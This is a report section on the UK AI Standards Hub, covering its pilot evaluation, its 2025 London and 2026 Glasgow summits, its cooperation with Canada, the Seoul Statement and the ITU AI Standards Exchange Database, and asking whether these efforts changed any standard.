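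The Hub has mostly contributed information. It runs a database and published Smith's post, which gave readers a critical account of JTC 21 and a way to follow the drafts. Its more direct connection to the committees is through its founding partner BSI.

EN 18286 is a good example of Ostmann's point in Glasgow that standards can help organisations comply with regulation. It is weaker evidence for international cooperation, because the countries that agreed on it were the members of CEN and CENELEC. The joint work on ISO/IEC 24970 is closer to what advocates of shared standards want. If the Commission cites the finished standard, companies could use one international text for logging both inside and outside the EU.

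## What have the Hub's summits and partnerships with other countries achieved?

The AI Standards Hub has held two global summits, exchanged information with organisations in several countries and become a partner in an international database of AI standards. Its clearest result abroad is in Canada, where the national standards body drew on the Hub's experience when it built a similar hub. Published accounts of the summits include no example of an AI standard that changed because of them.

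### The 2023 evaluation

The government's evaluation of the Hub covers only the six-month pilot, which ended in March 2023, two years before the first summit. Taylor and colleagues, of the consultancy Oxford Information Labs, used a survey of the Hub's users, 16 interviews, a questionnaire for the partners and the government department that funded the Hub, and the partners' monitoring reports. The evaluators were independent, but the department had run the survey and the interviews.

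Only 29 people answered the survey, about 3% of the 869 who had opened accounts. They rated statements from 1 to 10, and the evaluators counted 6 or more as agreement. Sixteen of the 24 people who rated the statement (67%) agreed that the Hub was helping the UK's AI community to have an "internationally recognised voice" in the development of standards. The evaluation also reports 56% agreement among 25 people for what it prints as the same statement. The questionnaire also asked about the UK's voice in market behaviour and in policy decisions, so the lower figure probably belongs to one of those questions.

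Taylor and colleagues warned that the sample was small and that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply. The survey also measured users' impressions, and the evaluators didn't survey foreign standards bodies, which would have been better able to judge whether British contributions had gained influence.

During the Hub's pilot, its partners dealt with NIST in the United States, the Standards Council of Canada, the OECD, the German engineering association VDE and organisations in Singapore and Taiwan. They held a workshop for certification bodies on ISO/IEC 42001 months before the standard was published. Visitors went from the Hub's database to BSI's draft standards 793 times, and the Hub encouraged people to comment on four drafts. The evaluation doesn't report how many people commented or whether a committee accepted any of their suggestions.

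Taylor and colleagues called the pilot "extremely successful" but advised the Hub to refine its international strategy. Users understood that the Hub wanted influence abroad but were unsure whether to spend their own time and money on international committees. The partners' more ambitious idea was an International AI Standards Network that would link similar initiatives in other countries, with the Hub as its secretariat. The summits later brought many of the likely members together, but as a yearly event rather than a permanent organisation.

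### London, March 2025

The Hub held its first summit on 17 and 18 March 2025 with the OECD, the UN human rights office and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups. Paul Gaskell, the British official responsible for digital standards, later said that people from more than 40 countries attended.

According to the programme in the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2025*, senior figures from ISO, IEC, BSI, the Standards Council of Canada and the European telecommunications standards body ETSI shared a panel on the first day. Measurement institutes from the United States, Korea, Germany and the UK described how they test AI. Another panel, with speakers from Kenya and Brazil, discussed why some regions take little part in writing standards.

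The second day was about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The organisers wanted AI safety researchers and standards bodies to work more closely together. Safety researchers have recent evidence about how advanced models behave, while standards bodies have established procedures for turning evidence into agreed requirements. The director of the UK's AI Security Institute and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, joined speakers from IEEE and NPL to discuss where their work might converge.

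Ostmann spoke on a later panel with Kit Kitamura of Japan's AI Safety Institute and Naying Hu of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. The other speakers were Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Marta Ziosi of Oxford. The programme doesn't give the panel's topic.

A policy paper from the year before suggests why that mix of countries could be useful. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that government safety institutes help write standards for the most advanced AI, because they have technical staff, contacts abroad and the standing to bring national experts together. It compares three groups of countries that could do this:

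| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The wide membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

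The ratings are judgements, but they show a trade-off: a small group of allies can agree quickly, but countries outside it have little reason to accept the result. The paper recommends using all three groups, with the safety institutes keeping their work consistent. That would give a few young institutes a lot of work, and national standards bodies would still have to vote for any text meant to become an ISO standard. Ostmann's London panel most closely resembled the group that includes China, though it had no speaker from the US government.

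The paper also uses a 2024 article for UNESCO in which Ostmann and Christopher Thomas divided standards by purpose into five types: terminology, management processes, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces between systems. The paper merges measurement with product testing, then uses the types to decide which group of countries should write which standards.

### Glasgow, March 2026

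The second summit, on 16 and 17 March 2026, was about measurement and AI assurance, which means testing, auditing, certification and other ways of showing that an AI system or its developer meets stated requirements. The London partners returned, and The Data Lab and Responsible Ai UK joined them. Only invited people could attend in person, but the Hub streamed the sessions online. Ostmann spoke on the regulation panel, according to the programme in AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026*.

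One session compared how countries test AI. Speakers from NIST, the Standards Council of Canada, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and NPL each had five minutes to describe their national approach before a discussion of how to align these approaches. Such comparisons can help regulators judge foreign test results, though a panel can't commit any government to accepting them.

A workshop on assurance produced the summit's most specific findings. Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that 52% of attendees named low demand for assurance as one of the biggest gaps. Companies rarely paid outsiders to check their systems, and the service they requested least was monitoring of systems already in use. When the organisers asked how to raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, such as public registers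 of AI uses and incident reporting.

The audience was mostly specialists, and Pratt works for the Partnership on AI, which ran the workshop with NPL and promotes its own voluntary frameworks. Still, even an audience interested in standards most often chose legislation. If companies won't pay for checks that no law requires, better standards alone may do little to produce the evidence that regulators would need to share.

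The summit also drew specialists from abroad. In its account, *Metrology as a cornerstone for trustworthy AI*, the Dutch measurement institute VSL describes a frequent question: "how do we know when an AI system is good enough?" VSL's answer was to keep measuring, since a single calibration can't cover a system whose performance may change.

Only two of the nearly 70 speakers listed for Glasgow came from institutions based in Asia, Africa or Latin America, compared with nine of about 60 for London. The two were Wan Sie Lee of Singapore and Barbara Glover of the African Union's development agency. In Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025), the Turing had described closer collaboration between the global north and south as one of the Hub's purposes. The speaker lists don't show who attended or watched online, but by this measure the Hub moved away from that aim.

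### Canada

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) has had the closest documented relationship with the Hub. It was one of the Hub's contacts during the pilot and sent speakers to both summits. According to the AI Governance Tracker, SCC and Statistics Canada opened an online hub in May 2025 that teaches people, especially in small businesses, about standards for AI and data governance. In its national AI strategy of June 2026, Canada promised to renew funding for SCC's AI programme.

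BSI's *Canada–UK standards bodies extend cooperation to 2028* (2026) states that the British Hub "informed" the Canadian one. BSI has an interest in saying so, because it helped found the Hub. It doesn't specify which features SCC copied. In the same announcement, SCC's chief executive, Chantal Guay, spoke of "advancing responsible AI through shared expertise" but didn't mention the Hub. The claim is plausible, since the two hubs have similar purposes and their staff were in contact more than two years before the Canadian one opened.

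Canada would probably have done something similar anyway. SCC already had a programme on AI and data governance standards, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Discerning Signal From Noise* (2023), a study prepared for SCC, appeared only three months after the British Hub opened. The Hub seems to have given SCC a working example rather than the original idea. The London summit can't have contributed much either, because it took place only two months before the Canadian launch.

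The formal agreement is between BSI and SCC, and the Hub isn't a party to it. The two bodies renewed it in February 2026 under the Canada–UK trade agreement, promising to work together at ISO and IEC, share their forecasts of AI priorities and give businesses clearer information. Three months earlier, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN, CENELEC and SCC strengthen our cooperation on standards to support trade* (2025) announced that SCC had also renewed its agreement with the European bodies.

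### Contacts with other countries

The Hub's links with other countries consist mainly of speakers at its events:

| Country | Documented contact |
|---|---|
| Australia | A government official spoke on assurance in London |
| China | A CAICT researcher spoke in London |
| Japan | An expert from the AI Safety Institute spoke in London |
| Kenya | A manager from the national standards body spoke in London |
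| Korea | Four speakers in London; a presentation about the Hub in Seoul |
| Philippines | A government official and a university dean attended in London |
| Singapore | Contact during the pilot; a government speaker in Glasgow |
| United States | Contact with NIST during the pilot; a NIST speaker at both summits |

None of these contacts is a formal agreement with the Hub, but they can still spread ideas. After London, Batapa-Sigue recommended that the Philippines write a national roadmap for AI standards, set up voluntary certification and align its work with the OECD and its neighbours in Southeast Asia. These were an official's proposals, and she doesn't report in her account that the government adopted them.

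Some countries have formalised their cooperation on AI safety outside the Hub. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) sets out cooperation between the two countries' AI safety institutes. Canada's institute has a similar memorandum with Korea's. Under it, the institutes will exchange methods and support interoperable standards for evaluating advanced AI, according to the Agassiz-Harrison Observer's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*.

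### The Seoul Statement

The standards organisations ISO, IEC and ITU issued the Seoul Statement, which sets out their own commitments, on 2 December 2025 at their International AI Standards Summit in Korea. The Seoul Declaration is a separate set of commitments by governments, which ten countries and the EU signed in May 2024 at a summit on AI safety. The Hub's programme for Glasgow confused the two in its description of a session on human rights.

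ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) gives the full text. The organisations promise to consider AI's effects on people and society when they write standards, to improve their understanding of how standards relate to human rights, to involve a wider range of participants, and to work with companies and governments on training. The text sets no deadlines or targets and doesn't assign the work to particular committees, so it will be hard to tell whether they keep these promises.

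Attendance at the summit was lower than the organisers had expected. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), published on the opening day, gave an expected attendance of more than 300 participants from 65 countries, but ITU later counted about 270 from 49.

The Hub's part in this was small. According to techUK (2025), a British trade association, a main-stage session presented the Hub's three years of work. In Glasgow three months later, the Hub held a panel where IEC, ISO, ETSI and BSI discussed how they were putting the Statement into practice. This kind of follow-up could be valuable if it happened every year, because the same officials would have to report their progress each time.

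### The AI Standards Exchange Database

The Hub has a more lasting role in the AI Standards Exchange Database, which ITU launched in Geneva on 11 July 2025. The idea came from the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 UN agreement that called for an exchange of information about AI standards. ISO, IEC and ITU proposed the database a month later, and ITU built it in partnership with IEEE, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the Hub.

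The database lets users search several organisations' standards by industry and by the human activity that an AI system performs. For example, users can filter the list for standards on AI in health and follow a link to the publisher. ITU doesn't store the documents, and users still have to buy those that the publisher sells. The collection had more than 700 standards and reports at its launch. It now has more than 870, including work in progress, according to ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*.

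This overlaps with the Hub's own database, which is several years older. At the launch, Bilel Jamoussi of ITU said that talks with the Hub had aimed "to ensure we don't duplicate", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). The Hub was still updating its separate database in April 2026. Keeping both may be reasonable, since the Hub's includes documents from national bodies, such as the German engineers' association VDI, and lets users discuss each standard, while ITU's concentrates on international organisations. But both need staff to keep them current, and a small company looking for the right standard now has to find out which one to trust.

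### Has any of this changed a standard?

For a summit to change a standard, someone has to take an idea from it to a standards committee and persuade the members. Some speakers were well placed to do that. James Gealy, who spoke in Glasgow, helps lead JTC 21's project on AI risk management and edits an international document on testing large language models. Tatjana Evas, who spoke in London, represents the EU AI Office in both JTC 21 and SC 42. The Hub can therefore reach people who are able to influence standards, but their attendance doesn't show that they changed a draft because of what they heard.

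It may also be too early to tell. ISO standards take so long to develop that a proposal from the London summit could still be at the drafting stage in December 2026. The Hub could test its influence by tracking which of the comments people submit after its events reach the final text. During the pilot, one of its partners suggested a similar measure, the percentage by which the Hub had increased British participation. Taylor and colleagues recommended adding measures of international engagement, with targets.

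Philippe Metzger, the head of the IEC, called the exchange database a valuable step but said that standards organisations would ultimately "be measured against real outcomes".

### Do more forums reduce duplication?

At the database launch, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that the growing number of standards often confused governments and companies, and that the organisations writing them should meet regularly to reduce overlap. He also warned against centralising the work, because nobody yet knows all the directions AI will take.

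The number of meetings has grown as well. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists its own governance day, the standards summits in New Delhi and Seoul, SC 42, IEEE's programme and several regional efforts. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* also mentions a new UN forum on AI, which will meet again in May 2027, and China's plans for alternative institutions. These forums all rely on the same limited group of experts. Large companies and governments can send someone to most of them, but a charity or small firm may have to choose one, so extra forums can weaken the wide participation they are meant to encourage.

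A forum is most likely to reduce duplication when it brings together organisations that are about to start similar work. Standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are a current example. Pratt found in March 2026 that ISO was still at an early stage of planning its guidance on agents. A few months later, in *AI for Good 2026*, Onoe (2026) announced an ITU group on how to identify agents and decide whether to trust them. ISO, IEC and ITU already have a joint group to coordinate their programmes. If that group settles who covers what before drafting begins, companies could get one set of rules for identifying an agent instead of two.
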